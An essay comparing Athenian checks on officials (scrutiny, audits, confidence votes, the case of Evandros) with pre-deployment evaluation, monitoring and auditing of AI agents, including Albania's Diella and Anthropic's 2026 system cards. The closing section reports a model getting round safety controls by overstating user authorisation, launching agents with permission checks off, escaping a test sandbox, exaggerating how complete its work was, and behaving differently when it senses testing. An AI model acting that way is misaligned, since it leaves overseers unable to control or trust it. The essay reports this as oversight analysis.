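# Checks before and after office: what ancient Athens shows about overseeing AI agents

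## How Athens checked its officials, and how AI agents are checked now

Classical Athens, the democracy of the fifth and fourth centuries BC, left most of its administration to ordinary citizens who served for a year. Nearly all of these officials faced a scrutiny (*dokimasia*) after they were selected and before they took up the post, and a final audit (*euthyna*, plural *euthynai*) of their accounts and conduct when they left it. During their terms, their fellow citizens voted at regular intervals on whether they were doing their work well.

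Companies and governments now face a similar problem with AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools or accounts with limited human direction at each step. An agent may order supplies, issue documents or change running software. Once it is allowed to act in ways that bind or affect other people, it holds authority, much as an Athenian treasurer did. Whoever grants that authority has to decide how much to rely on tests beforehand and how much on review afterwards.

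### Who held office, and how many

Most Athenian officials sat on boards, typically of ten men, one from each of the tribes that made up the citizen body. *The Athenian Constitution*, a treatise written in the later fourth century BC by Aristotle or possibly one of his pupils, lists boards that inspected market goods, repaired roads, leased out the silver mines and watched the price of grain. Athenians filled these posts by lot, but they elected the ten generals and the other military officers by open vote in the Assembly, which all adult male citizens could attend.

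A man could hold a military post as often as he was elected to it, but he could hold any other post only once, except a seat on the Council, which he could hold twice. The Council was a body of 500 citizens, chosen by lot for a year, that prepared business and supervised officials. Because of these limits on repeat service, a candidate for a civilian post had no record in the same job to examine at his scrutiny.

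The amount of checking Athens had to do depended on how many officials it had, and historians' estimates have differed by a factor of two. One passage of the treatise gives 700 officials at home and then, in a sentence that a copyist seems to have garbled, 700 more abroad. Many historians distrusted both figures and preferred about 350, a count based on the treatise's survey of the boards. Hansen (1980), in *Seven Hundred Archai in Classical Athens*, replied that the survey is incomplete. Leaving the Council aside, he found 322 to 329 posts in it and at least ninety more that it omits, including the board of ten in charge of the warships and dockyards. Together these make more than 400, even though the record survives only in fragments. Hansen concluded that 700 is probably right for the officials at home, not counting the 500 councillors.

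On those figures, the Athenians held about 1,200 scrutinies a year, more than three per calendar day. They must have held even more final audits, because some people outside Hansen's strict definition of an official also had to give an account. These included priests and the wealthy citizens who each took charge of a warship for a year, according to the summary of the audit law in Oranges's *Euthyna* (2021). With so many hearings, most must have been short and uneventful.

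### A treasurer's year

Suppose a man has been chosen by lot as one of the ten treasurers of Athena, who looked after the goddess's money and temple ornaments. An old law limited the post to the richest class of citizens, but by Aristotle's time nobody enforced it, and the man chosen served even if he was poor.

The treasurer first faced scrutiny in the people's court, where a large panel of ordinary citizens acted as judges and decided by majority vote. Only the nine archons, the senior civil officials, went before both the Council and the court. The treatise gives the questions put to the archons, and a treasurer probably heard similar ones. Each candidate was asked who his father, mother and two grandfathers were, and what his father's home district was. He was also asked whether he had a family shrine of Apollo and of Zeus, where they were, and where his family tomb was. Finally, he was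 asked whether he treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had served on the campaigns required of him. He called witnesses to support his answers. None of the questions concerned skill at the job, and historians still argue over what the scrutiny was for.

An open call followed: "Does any one wish to make any accusation against this man?" Athens had no public prosecution service and relied on any citizen who chose to bring a charge. If someone did, both sides spoke before the vote; otherwise the vote was held at once.

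Aristotle records a change in this last step. At one time, a single member cast the vote when no accuser appeared. Later everyone had to vote, so that a dishonest candidate who had got rid of his accusers might still fail. The reform guarded against capture, in which a check comes to serve the people it is meant to restrain, or their rivals. The Athenians had also let candidates rejected by the Council appeal to the court, so the Council's decision was no longer final.

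After passing the checks before office, the treasurer and his colleagues took over the statue of Athena, the golden figures of Victory, the other ornaments and the money in the presence of the Council. This handover fixed what they would have to answer for. Other boards worked in the same way, and some had their records cut in stone. Hansen quotes an inscription from the 320s BC in which the dockyard overseers state that they took over a sum from the previous year's board and passed it on to the next, so a reader could follow the money across three boards.

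Ten councillors, drawn by lot, checked officials' accounts in every prytany, a tenth of the year lasting 35 or 36 days. In each prytany the Assembly also held a confidence vote (*epicheirotonia*) on whether officials were doing their work well. A general who lost the vote stood trial. The court set the penalty if it convicted him, and he returned to his command if it acquitted him. A vote of this kind may have ended Pericles' generalship in 430 BC. A citizen could also denounce an official to the Council at any time for breaking the law.

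At the end of the year the treasurer handed the goods and money to his successors and faced his final audit. The first stage covered money. He gave his accounts to ten auditors (*logistai*), who were chosen by lot and had ten assistants. They were separate from the Council's committee, which had the same Greek name. The auditors then brought him before a court. Even an official who had handled no public funds had to declare so in writing, and no official could leave the country or freely dispose of his property until the whole process was over.

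Chapter 54 of the treatise sets out the penalties. A man convicted of stealing public money or taking bribes repaid ten times the amount. For misconduct, a looser charge that covered losses through unfair dealing, he paid the assessed sum, which doubled if he had not paid by the ninth prytany. The tenfold penalties did not double. An official who stole 100 drachmas therefore risked 1,000, so theft lost money on average once the chance of conviction passed one in ten. Single repayment deterred far less, since even certain conviction left the offender roughly where he had started, apart from the disgrace.

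In the second stage, anyone could bring a complaint. For three days after the court hearing, ten examiners (*euthynoi*), chosen by lot, one for each tribe, sat during market hours, each opposite the statue of his tribe's hero. The complainant wrote on a whitened tablet his own name, the official's name, the offence and the penalty he thought right. If the examiner found substance in the complaint, he sent it to the judges who handled that tribe's cases if it was private, or to the archons who scheduled the courts if it was public. If the archons accepted it, a court heard the official's case a second time, and its verdict was final. Complainants therefore had little time to prepare, and a public complaint needed approval from both the examiner and the archons before it reached a court.

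The final audit could also cover much more than an official's accounts. When the Athenians restored their democracy in 403 BC, after the brief, violent rule of a junta known as the Thirty, they excluded the junta's members from the general amnesty unless they submitted to a final audit. Oranges takes this as evidence that citizens used the procedure to judge an official's loyalty to the democracy as well as his honesty. She also notes that the judges of the people's court were accountable to nobody, and comic poets made fun of them for it.

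### The same stages for an AI agent

Usually one organisation, the developer, builds an AI agent and another, the deployer, puts it to work, though one company may do both. Before release, the developer runs pre-deployment evaluations, which test the system's abilities and behaviour, and may publish the results in a report called a system card. Monitoring means checking the agent's actions while it is in use, either as it takes them or soon afterwards. A post-deployment audit reviews a period of use to establish what the agent did and whether it kept to its mandate. The developer's or deployer's own staff can carry out any of these checks, as can an outside auditor, a reviewer not employed by the organisation under review, regardless of who pays for the work.

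| Athenian check | Nearest check on an AI agent | Where the likeness breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny | Pre-deployment evaluation | The Athenian questions covered a man's family, standing and past duties; the tests cover abilities and behaviour |
| Accounts in every prytany | Monitoring | Software can record every action, far more than any treasurer wrote down |
| Confidence vote | A decision to keep, restrict or withdraw the agent | The Assembly voted on a fixed schedule; a deployer may never set one |
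| Accounts before the auditors and a court | Post-deployment audit | The treasurer's year ended by law; an agent may run on indefinitely |
| Complaints to the examiners | Complaints and incident reports from users and outsiders | Athenians could often see an official at work; outsiders rarely have an agent's records |
| Handover to the next board | Transfer of logs, passwords and unfinished tasks when a new system takes over | The Council watched the treasurers; a company can change systems in private |

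The end of the term matters because it set the date of an Athenian official's final audit, so neither he nor his friends could choose it. An AI agent that handles a town hall's purchasing has no such date unless a law or contract sets one. Otherwise, it is reviewed only when somebody asks, and the people best placed to ask may be the ones who bought the system.

Athens's penalties do not carry over directly either. An AI agent owns nothing, so its developer or deployer would have to pay a tenfold fine, and someone would first have to work out which of them was at fault. Athens also examined its 1,200 men one at a time, and a bad treasurer who slipped through was one of ten on his board. A developer can test one model and then run thousands of copies of it. Thorough testing therefore costs far less per copy, but any flaw the tests miss is present in every copy.

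### Diella, an AI with a minister's title

In September 2025 Albania gave an AI system called Diella a seat in its cabinet. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's online portal, where it helped people find services and obtain documents. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*).

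Diella has so far had much less authority than the title of minister suggests. The government presented it as a remedy for corruption in public purchasing, but IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Edi Rama, expected it to monitor purchases and evaluate bids "eventually". On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement and said that his government was ready to start building the electronic system for it. According to the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, humans will continue to make the decisions.

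Rama's speech that day makes the promise harder to interpret. He said that Diella would supervise how technical specifications were written, spending limits calculated and bids assessed. It would also use more than forty public registers to keep a virtual file on every business, so that bidders no longer had to collect paperwork. If an AI system has helped to write the specification and rank the bids, the official who signs the contract still makes the decision in law, but perhaps not in practice. Hasanaliaj had already asked in April, in *Albania's AI Turn* (2026), who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions.

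Little in Diella's appointment resembles a scrutiny. Rama presented his nominee to parliament, where opposition members banged their fists on their desks and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. IntelliNews mentions no test of whether the system was fit for the post. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but in August 2026 it had yet to set out fully how Diella would oversee tenders. A final audit requires auditable records, but it also requires an auditor, a date and a procedure for what happens if the auditor finds something wrong.

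AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, has come under much harsher scrutiny. In December 2025 the Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025) reported that special anti-corruption prosecutors had accused AKSHI's director and deputy director of working with criminal intermediaries to control tenders. By August 2026, according to IntelliNews, which drew on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, both officials and two company owners faced charges and a seizure order covered more than €40 million in assets, but nobody had yet been indicted. The headline on Pérez's article overstates the affair by linking the AI minister itself to it, since Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The case still bears on how far anyone should trust the system, because testing Diella alone would not assess the people who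 can alter it.

As of late 2026, Diella remains in office. The prime minister told the United Nations in September that he created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026), written for the public broadcaster in November, still calls Diella a minister. A second assistant, Gjoni, is due to join it in the new procurement system, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. For now, Diella is an assistant for public services with a minister's rank, and its procurement duties are still being prepared.

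### What survives of the Athenian record

The evidence for the Athenian checks comes from a treatise, inscriptions and courtroom speeches, each with different weaknesses. Aristotle's treatise gives the rules of its own day but almost no information about how often anyone failed the checks. Oranges finds only two sources that describe the final audit at all systematically: two passages of the treatise, and part of a speech by the politician Aeschines against a man named Ctesiphon. Both sources date from about the same time, and it is uncertain how much of what they describe already applied in the fifth century.

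Aeschines also had a motive to make the law on audits sound as broad as possible. He was prosecuting Ctesiphon for proposing to honour the politician Demosthenes before Demosthenes had completed his final audit. Hansen nevertheless trusts Aeschines' paraphrase, because Demosthenes, who spoke for the defence, never accused him of misquoting the law. This is an argument from silence, but a fairly strong one, since Demosthenes had every reason to object and the judges had just heard the text read aloud.

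Inscriptions don't have that bias. They preserve lists of temple treasure, naval equipment and debts, often from uneventful years, and they include boards that the treatise leaves out. They seldom show whether officials reported the figures honestly.

The speeches are the most vivid source but the least representative. An official who passed his final audit unchallenged gave nobody a reason to write or preserve a speech. Oranges catalogues the audits of named men between 478 and 330 BC in nineteen main entries. Twelve of those entries concern generals, who held only ten of roughly 700 posts. If the Athenians carried out 1,200 audits a year for even two-thirds of that period, they completed more than 100,000. Rama made a similar point about news reports in his November speech, saying that one failed operation becomes a scandal while 60,000 successful ones a year go unreported. The comparison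 suits Athens well, though he was defending his own government's purchasing record.

Political rivalry skews the sample further. The final audit gave a politician's enemies a regular, legal occasion to attack him, and a single citizen with a plausible charge could start proceedings. A famous prosecution may therefore reflect theft, a personal feud, or both, so historians cannot calculate a rate of misconduct from the number of known convictions. In most of these disputes only one side's speech survives, and often the verdict is lost too.

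## The scrutiny of Evandros in 382 BC

In the summer of 382 BC, on the second-to-last day of the Athenian year, the Council examined Evandros, who was due to become archon. The title, used alone, meant the senior of the nine archons, and the Athenians named the year after him. Evandros was a replacement for Leodamas, the first man chosen, whom the Council had already rejected.

The speech attacking Evandros survives as Lysias's *On the Scrutiny of Evandros* (translated 1930), though its opening is lost. Lysias wrote it to be delivered by a client whose name is unknown. Evandros's reply is lost, so almost everything known about him comes from an enemy.

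### An accusation from the civil war

The charges went back to 404 BC, when Athens lost its long war with Sparta and the Spartans put the Thirty in power. *Political Oratory*, a Binghamton University study guide, describes what followed. The Thirty limited citizenship to 3,000 men of means and expelled the rest. They exiled or murdered opponents, and later killed some people purely for their wealth. Democratic exiles marched from Phyle, a fort near the border, to the port of Piraeus, and by 403 they had restored the democracy. Both sides then swore to an amnesty that forbade Athenians to "remember wrongs" against each other. Ordinary citizens who had stayed in the city under the Thirty kept their rights and could hold office.

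Evandros had stayed, and according to his accuser he had served the Thirty in the cavalry and on their Council, and had committed offences against the people. The accuser adds that witnesses had testified to Evandros's "stained hands", which the translator takes to refer to murders carried out for the regime.

Evandros still took office. The list of archons has Euandros, another spelling of the name, for 382/1. About thirty years later Demosthenes, in *Against Timocrates* (translated 1935), reminded a court that it had put a man to death for proposing a bad law in "the archonship of Evander". Athenians would hardly have dated a trial by a man who never held the post. This does not show why the judges passed him. They may have disbelieved the charges, thought the amnesty covered them, or felt it was too late to find anyone else.

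### Good behaviour under restraint

The accuser expected Evandros to describe himself as an orderly man who minded his own business. He told the Council to ignore this, since there was now "no chance for him to be licentious". He argued that other people prevented Evandros from doing wrong under the democracy, so the Council should judge him by what he did under the Thirty, when he could act as he liked.

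The accuser dealt with the family's generosity in a similar way. Evandros's father had won the people's confidence by paying for public services and then, the accuser alleges, helped to overthrow the democracy. Demosthenes later made a related claim about politicians who went wrong after years of honest service. He said the Athenians had concluded that the honesty was "part of a scheme to attract confidence".

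Some Athenians admitted to a milder version of this calculation. In Lysias's *Defense Against a Charge of Subverting the Democracy* (1930), a man who had also stayed in the city tells a court that he took charge of a warship five times and fought in four sea battles. He says he spent more than the state required, partly so he could defend himself better if he ever got into trouble. The city gained from his spending, but a man planning a coup would have had the same reason to spend.

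This defendant uses the argument against Evandros in his own favour. He says that under the Thirty, when doing wrong was easy and doing right was hard, he had nobody arrested, punished no enemy and made no money from other people's misfortunes. He argues that a man who behaved well then can be trusted under a government that would punish wrongdoing at once. Lysias used the same principle in a prosecution and a defence, and it is sound in both. Conduct reveals most about a person when he could have acted otherwise with little risk to himself. Developers have a similar difficulty judging AI systems that behave differently when they are tested.

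Taken strictly, though, the principle makes it impossible to recover from a bad record. Evandros had lived under the democracy for 21 years, apparently without a conviction, and his accuser gave him no credit for this. The accuser in Lysias's *Against Philon, On his Scrutiny* (1930) was less absolute. He attacks Philon, who had been chosen by lot for the Council, but tells him he can claim his seat later, once he has reformed and done the city a service as great as the wrong he did it.

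The argument also needs reliable evidence about the period without restraint, but this was hard to find. In Lysias's *Before the Council* (1930), Mantitheus, probably a candidate for the Council, denied that he had served in the cavalry or lived in Athens under the Thirty. His opponents relied on a register of cavalrymen. He replied that it left out many who admitted serving and included some who had been abroad, and that anyone who wished could get his name erased.

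After the restoration, the officers of each tribe had to list the men who had drawn a state allowance for cavalry equipment, so that the city could recover the money. An officer who left a man out had to cover the loss himself. Mantitheus was not on these lists, and he argued that this penalty made them more believable than the register. That is a good reason to prefer one document to another, whether or not he was telling the truth. The historian Stephen Todd, in *The Athenian Procedure(s) of Dokimasia*, considers Mantitheus's record for those years pretty shaky.

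### No time to choose another man

The accuser also warned the Council that Evandros's supporters might say rejecting him would leave no time to choose anyone else and nobody to perform the ancestral sacrifices.

He answered that time had run out. An archon had to pass scrutiny in the people's court as well as the Council. The next day was the last of the year, when the city sacrificed to Zeus the Saviour and no court could lawfully sit, so even if the Council approved Evandros, he could not complete his scrutiny before the new year. Meanwhile the king-archon, who was responsible for religion, could offer the sacrifices with his colleagues, as they had done in the past. The accuser hinted that Evandros had contrived the delay, and asked what such a man would do with a whole year in office.

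This is a strong reply on the facts he gives, because a deadline has no bearing on whether a candidate is fit for office. It only makes rejecting him more disruptive, and the Athenians could reduce the disruption by having someone stand in. Since Evandros did become archon, either the court heard him a few days into the new year while the king-archon covered for him, or someone let him skip the hearing.

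The rejection of Leodamas had made the problem worse, because each rejected candidate left less time to examine the next. The judges could reject Leodamas and still expect to have an archon by the new year. They were much less free to reject his replacement, Evandros, even if the evidence against him was stronger.

### One seat among 500, or a post held alone

The accuser argued that the scrutiny for the archonship should be stricter than for any other post. A councillor, he said, served for a single year with 499 others, who could easily stop him if he tried to do wrong. Evandros would hold the archonship by himself, and afterwards he would sit for life on the Areopagus, the ancient council of former archons that tried murder cases. The accuser asked his listeners to imagine a man who deserved to be tried for murder judging other people's murder trials, and taking charge of orphans whose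 fathers he had helped to kill.

A "stricter" scrutiny for archons could mean rejecting a candidate on evidence too weak to keep him off the Council. Suppose the judges put the chance that the charges are true at *p*, and that approving a guilty man would do the city harm *H* while rejecting an innocent one would do it harm *C*. They should then reject the candidate when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If a bad councillor does as much harm as the loss of a good one, the judges should reject a candidate they think more likely guilty than not. If a bad archon does nine times as much harm as the loss of a good one, they should reject a candidate when the chance of guilt is above one in ten.

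The plea about the deadline belongs in the same calculation, because it is a claim that *C* was high. Rejection probably did the man himself only modest harm. Todd finds no evidence of any penalty beyond losing the post, although the public disgrace must have hurt.

The accuser exaggerated the danger of the archonship itself. By the 380s the office had much less political power than its title suggests, and an archon, like any other official, faced a final audit at the end of his year. The accuser's concern about the Areopagus was more justified, because a badly chosen member could serve there for decades.

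### Men tested under two governments

Evandros would probably plead the amnesty. His accuser had heard that he would present the scrutiny as a threat to everyone who had stayed in the city, and would remind the Council of its oaths. The argument was shrewd, since many Council members had presumably stayed there too.

In reply, the accuser praised most of them. He said the Athenians rightly honoured the decent men of the city no less than the exiles who had marched on Phyle. The exiles had shown their character only under democracy, so nobody knew how they would behave under an oligarchy, while the decent men of the city had behaved well under both. The people had since made these men generals, cavalry commanders and ambassadors, he said, and had never regretted it.

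This is the most original argument in the speech, and there is sense in it, because a person who has behaved well under two very different sets of incentives is better known than one who has faced only one. But it underrates the exiles, who had risked their lives to resist the Thirty. That was itself a severe test of how they would act when an oligarchy took power. The argument also counts against the accuser. Near the end of the speech, Lysias has him say that he came of age after the Thirty had fallen, as proof that he took no part in their crimes. By his own reasoning, this also makes his character less well known than that of an honest man who had stayed in the city.

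Elsewhere he overstates how strict the Council was. He says the councillors would reject any candidate listed on the tablets as a cavalryman under the Thirty, even if no one accused him. But some years earlier Mantitheus had told the Council that many of those cavalrymen were already councillors and that others had become generals and cavalry commanders. He said that if he had served, he would have admitted it and shown that he had harmed no one. Each speaker probably described the practice that suited him, though attitudes may instead have hardened between the two speeches. The approval of Evandros fits Mantitheus's version better.

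### What the scrutiny was meant to test

The set questions about family, taxes and military service did not address whether a man could do the job, and neither did any of these arguments. Some posts had further requirements, which Todd takes from an earlier handbook by Lipsius, but these did not measure skill either. A general had to own land in Attica, the territory of Athens, and a councillor had to be at least thirty. The king-archon had to have a wife who had not been married before.

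The Athenians did test quality in other settings, often using the same family of words for it. The Council examined cavalrymen and their horses. A public slave tested silver coins, and specialists helped check the condition of ships and their gear. Public speakers also faced a scrutiny, but only when somebody challenged them. Aristotle's account repeatedly uses the language of fitness for the cavalry, but never for officials. The philosopher Theophrastus wrote that those who examine candidates should choose the most suitable, but he was recommending a policy to cities in general.

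Historians have therefore had to work out what the scrutiny of officials was for. J. W. Headlam argued in 1891 that it dealt only with legal qualifications, and compared it to producing a birth certificate. He regarded political accusations as an abuse that arose at the end of the war with Sparta, after two oligarchic revolutions. Georg Busolt held the older view that the scrutiny removed unsuitable men and so made up for the risks of choosing officials by lot.

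In 1983, Gabriel Adeleye argued for a broad view, closer to Busolt's, that the judges examined a man's whole life. Two passages best support this view. Mantitheus tells the Council that candidates at a scrutiny have a right to give an account of their entire lives. The orator Dinarchus, in a later attack on the politician Aristogeiton, includes personal character among the things officials were asked about.

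Both passages come from speakers with something to gain. Mantitheus wanted to move quickly past the years of the Thirty to his better record afterwards. Dinarchus wanted to discredit Aristogeiton, and no other version of the questions includes character. Todd also points out that several matters that look purely moral today were legal ones in Athens. A man could lose his rights as a citizen for mistreating his parents, avoiding military service or owing money to the state.

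Headlam wrote just before Aristotle's treatise was published, so he did not know that the set questions were followed by an open call for accusers, with no limit on what they could raise. Lysias's surviving scrutiny speeches focus much more on what candidates did in 404/3 than on the set questions. On Todd's reading, the questions defined what it was to be a citizen, and the call then let accusers raise almost anything else.

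Philon's case shows the two ideas of the scrutiny in conflict. His accuser, a serving councillor, alleges that during the civil war Philon packed up his belongings and moved over the border to Oropus, where he lived as a resident foreigner and joined neither side. The accuser also alleges that Philon robbed old men in the countryside who were too frail to join the democrats. Philon reportedly argued that if staying away had been a crime, there would have been a law against it. Lysias has the accuser answer that no lawgiver had imagined a citizen could do such a thing.

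This is a weak legal argument, because it would let the Council punish anything it disliked and call the missing law an oversight. It makes more sense as an argument about whom to trust with a Council seat, since a man may break no law and still have shown that he will leave when the city is in danger. The accuser comes closer to the set questions when he says that Philon's mother gave a man outside the family three minae (300 drachmas) for her burial because she did not trust her son to see to it.

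Evidence that accusers used the scrutiny politically before the civil war would weaken Headlam's theory. The only firmly attested case is that of Theramenes, a leading politician whom the Athenians elected general and then rejected at his scrutiny, probably in 405. In another speech, Lysias attributes the rejection to Theramenes' lack of goodwill towards the democracy. But Lysias wrote it in about 399, after Theramenes had served as one of the Thirty, so hindsight may have influenced the explanation. Modern historians have suggested other reasons, such as his part in the trial of the generals who fought at Arginusae, or a partial loss of his civic rights. The judges' decision kept him out of only that one post, and a year later he had far more power.

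Later cases do not settle the matter. Aristogeiton, who was allegedly in debt to the state, failed his scrutiny for a post supervising the port's market. Meidias threatened to oppose his enemy Demosthenes at the scrutiny for the Council, apparently alleging homicide. Either charge, if true, could have been a sound legal ground for rejection, but the men's enemies surely had political motives for raising them.

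Todd once agreed with Headlam that the political use of the scrutiny was temporary and an abuse. He modified his view after reading about the United States Senate, which must confirm the president's nominees to the Supreme Court. Between 1793 and 1894, 21 nominations were rejected or withdrawn. From then until 1968, only one was rejected and two were withdrawn. The Senate then rejected two nominees in 1969–70 and another, Robert Bork, in 1987, and the hearings have since concentrated on nominees' judicial ideology. The constitutional clause on nominations did not change during this time. Todd does not press the parallel, but he suggests that one successful challenge can encourage others to copy it, so that political scrutinies go in and out of fashion.

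That explanation suits the Athenian evidence better than a single fixed purpose does, because it allows for a procedure that was dull in most years but bitter for a generation after a civil war. However, *Ethos in the Lysianic dokimasia-speeches concerning prospective magistrates* calls the function of the scrutiny "hotly debated" and suggests that its flexible form may have left more room for arguments about character.

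### Buying off accusers and settling scores

The scrutiny depended heavily on whoever turned up to accuse. Todd finds no board that prepared cases for the scrutiny, as the auditors and examiners did for the final audit, and no sign that a hearing could be adjourned. An accuser could come with a finished speech, while the candidate had to improvise unless he had expected trouble and paid a writer in advance, as Mantitheus evidently had.

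A candidate who expected an accuser could also try to get rid of him. Philon's accuser claims that some of the men preparing to speak for Philon had first tried, and failed, to win the accuser over. Aristotle gives this danger as the reason all the judges had to vote even when nobody accused the candidate. T. E. Rihll takes this rule as a sign that the Athenians meant the scrutiny to be a serious hurdle, whereas Todd thinks that a moral panic, or one scandalous case, would explain it.

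The compulsory vote was only a partial safeguard. When there was no accuser, the judges had heard only the candidate's answers and his witnesses, and they could reject him only on what they happened to know already. That might be enough to stop a notorious man, but it would do little against one who had embezzled quietly and paid off the only person able to prove it. The Council also voted by show of hands, rather than by ballot as the people's court did, so a candidate's friends there could see who had opposed him.

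Accusers could also abuse the procedure by targeting the innocent. The defendant in Lysias's speech on subverting the democracy says that informers liked to charge innocent men because they got the most money from them. He names three earlier politicians and accuses them of ruining the innocent and letting the guilty go for a bribe. If he is right, a rule that made everyone vote could not protect a candidate who paid to avoid a false charge, because nobody else would hear of the payment.

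Helping a candidate at his scrutiny could also be a way to gain influence. In a speech in the collection of Demosthenes, the speaker says that Stephanos supported Theogenes, a poor and inexperienced man of good family, at his scrutiny for king-archon, and presents this as part of a plot to gain a hold over him in office. Todd notes that Stephanos may have done no more than gather witnesses to prove that Theogenes was a citizen by birth.

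Thrasybulus, a politician from the district of Kollytos, had accused Leodamas and brought about his rejection, and he then undertook to defend Evandros. The lot was supposed to keep politicians from choosing the archon, but a politician who could remove the first candidate and protect the second would largely have made the choice himself. He would have had the best chance of succeeding late in the year, when there was no time left for a third candidate.

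There is no evidence that Thrasybulus planned this, and the accuser was hardly neutral. The accuser denied that he was acting for his friend Leodamas. He said Leodamas would prefer to see Evandros approved, because that would make the Council's rejection of Leodamas look unjust. He also warned the councillors that they were on trial before the whole city, which would notice if they treated the two men differently. It is fair to ask judges to be consistent, but he was using the rejection of Leodamas as an argument for rejecting Evandros.

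He ended by attacking Thrasybulus instead of Evandros. He alleged that Thrasybulus had taken money to stir up a revolution in Boeotia, had lost Athens an alliance by doing so, and had surrendered Athenian ships. He also accused him of extorting thirty minae from prisoners of war whose capture was Thrasybulus's own fault. None of these charges concerned Evandros's fitness to be archon. He then asked the Council to decide which of the two speakers to believe.

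Even at the time, it was unclear whether such attacks broke the amnesty. The accuser claimed that the man who wrote the law on scrutinies was thinking chiefly of those who had held office under the oligarchy. Hansen and others have inferred from this that the Athenians changed the law after 403 to exclude such men. Todd is doubtful, because Athenian speakers regularly credited a lawgiver with whatever intention suited their case. Y. Hashiba thought that the amnesty had no bearing on scrutinies, since candidates did not plead it in their defence. Todd answers that a defendant who relied on a technical protection risked sounding unsure of the facts, and the man charged with subverting the democracy did urge the judges to keep their oaths.

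Todd suggests that nobody knew the answer, because nobody had worked out in the summer of 403 how the amnesty would apply to a scrutiny. The Council and the courts then had to decide candidate by candidate, with an interested party on each side arguing for its own reading of the oaths. Christophe Feyel, in his 2009 book on the procedure, dates the end of these political scrutinies to about 380, as the generation that had fought the civil war died out.

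## Testing an AI agent before release

The men who judged Evandros had to rely on what others told them about his past. An AI developer can produce its own evidence by giving a model thousands of trial tasks before any customer depends on it, then changing one detail and running them all again.

Anthropic did this with its latest model, which it released on 9 November 2026 with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations must apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser ones. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's engineers had used the model for software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, so it was doing an agent's work well before release.

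### What a system card contains

Anthropic publishes a system card with every release. Its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dates from 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risks, hacking, responses to harmful requests, the safety of agents, alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the model's possible welfare and its general capabilities. Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests. Outside testers included METR (2026), a non-profit research group, which tested how well the model could do AI research.

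Some of these tests measure ability, or what a model can do at its best, and others measure conduct, or what it does when it could act differently. A low ability score can be reassuring, as when a model fails to plan a biological weapon, but only if the test drew out its full ability. Anthropic therefore ran much of its biology testing on a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

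| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: two long virology tasks | Anthropic, with tasks built by partner firms | 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable |
| Ability: finding the causes of faults that Anthropic's engineers had really solved | Anthropic | Below the 85% expected of a model that could replace research staff |
| Ability: open-ended research and conceptual argument | METR | Below expert level |
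| Conduct: behaviour in a large automated audit | Anthropic | Slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 |
| Conduct: single harmful requests | Anthropic | Undesirable answers somewhat more often than recent Claude models |
| Conduct: honesty when instructed to state falsehoods | Anthropic | Complied more often than recent models when the harm seemed low |

### Tests of ability

Mythos 5.2 did better than its predecessors in biology. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main figures in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new system card. Teams had 16 hours to write a scientific report with the model's help, on a scenario about either rare earths or bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. Thirteen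 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario thought they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic concluded that 5.2 had not reached the company's upper threshold for biological and chemical risk, the point at which a model could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Mowshowitz agrees but wants to know what higher number would have changed that conclusion.

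That is a fair complaint. For the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons, Anthropic set score cutoffs for several tests and applied the matching safeguards even though it was not certain the model had crossed that threshold. For the upper threshold, it relies heavily on a list of the model's weaknesses, such as few original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Reviewers documented these weaknesses, but almost any new model will still have some, and without a score fixed in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has changed its standard.

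The panels of experts were also small. When chemists tried Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third chemist rated it zero.

Many ability tests have become too easy. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic stopped running its older automated tests of AI research because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. Its main evidence that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers was that they had used the model extensively in their daily work and found that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was or ignored key instructions.

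This is probably better evidence than another high score on a test that no longer distinguishes between models. But it comes from employees of the company that wants to sell the model, and nobody outside the company can repeat it.

### Tests of conduct

The most useful evidence about Mythos 5.1's conduct also came from watching it work. Anthropic's monitoring caught it getting round safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found such cases in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. In a separate test, an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its closed test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

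Faults this rare are hard to find by testing alone. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in 10,000. A tester who runs *n* independent tasks will miss the fault with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*. To bring that chance below 5%, the tester needs about 30,000 tasks, all similar enough to the real work to provoke the same behaviour. If customers then give the model ten million tasks a day, it will misbehave about 1,000 times a day.

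Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, so developers conclude that good results in tests of conduct deserve less confidence. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic has drawn this conclusion.

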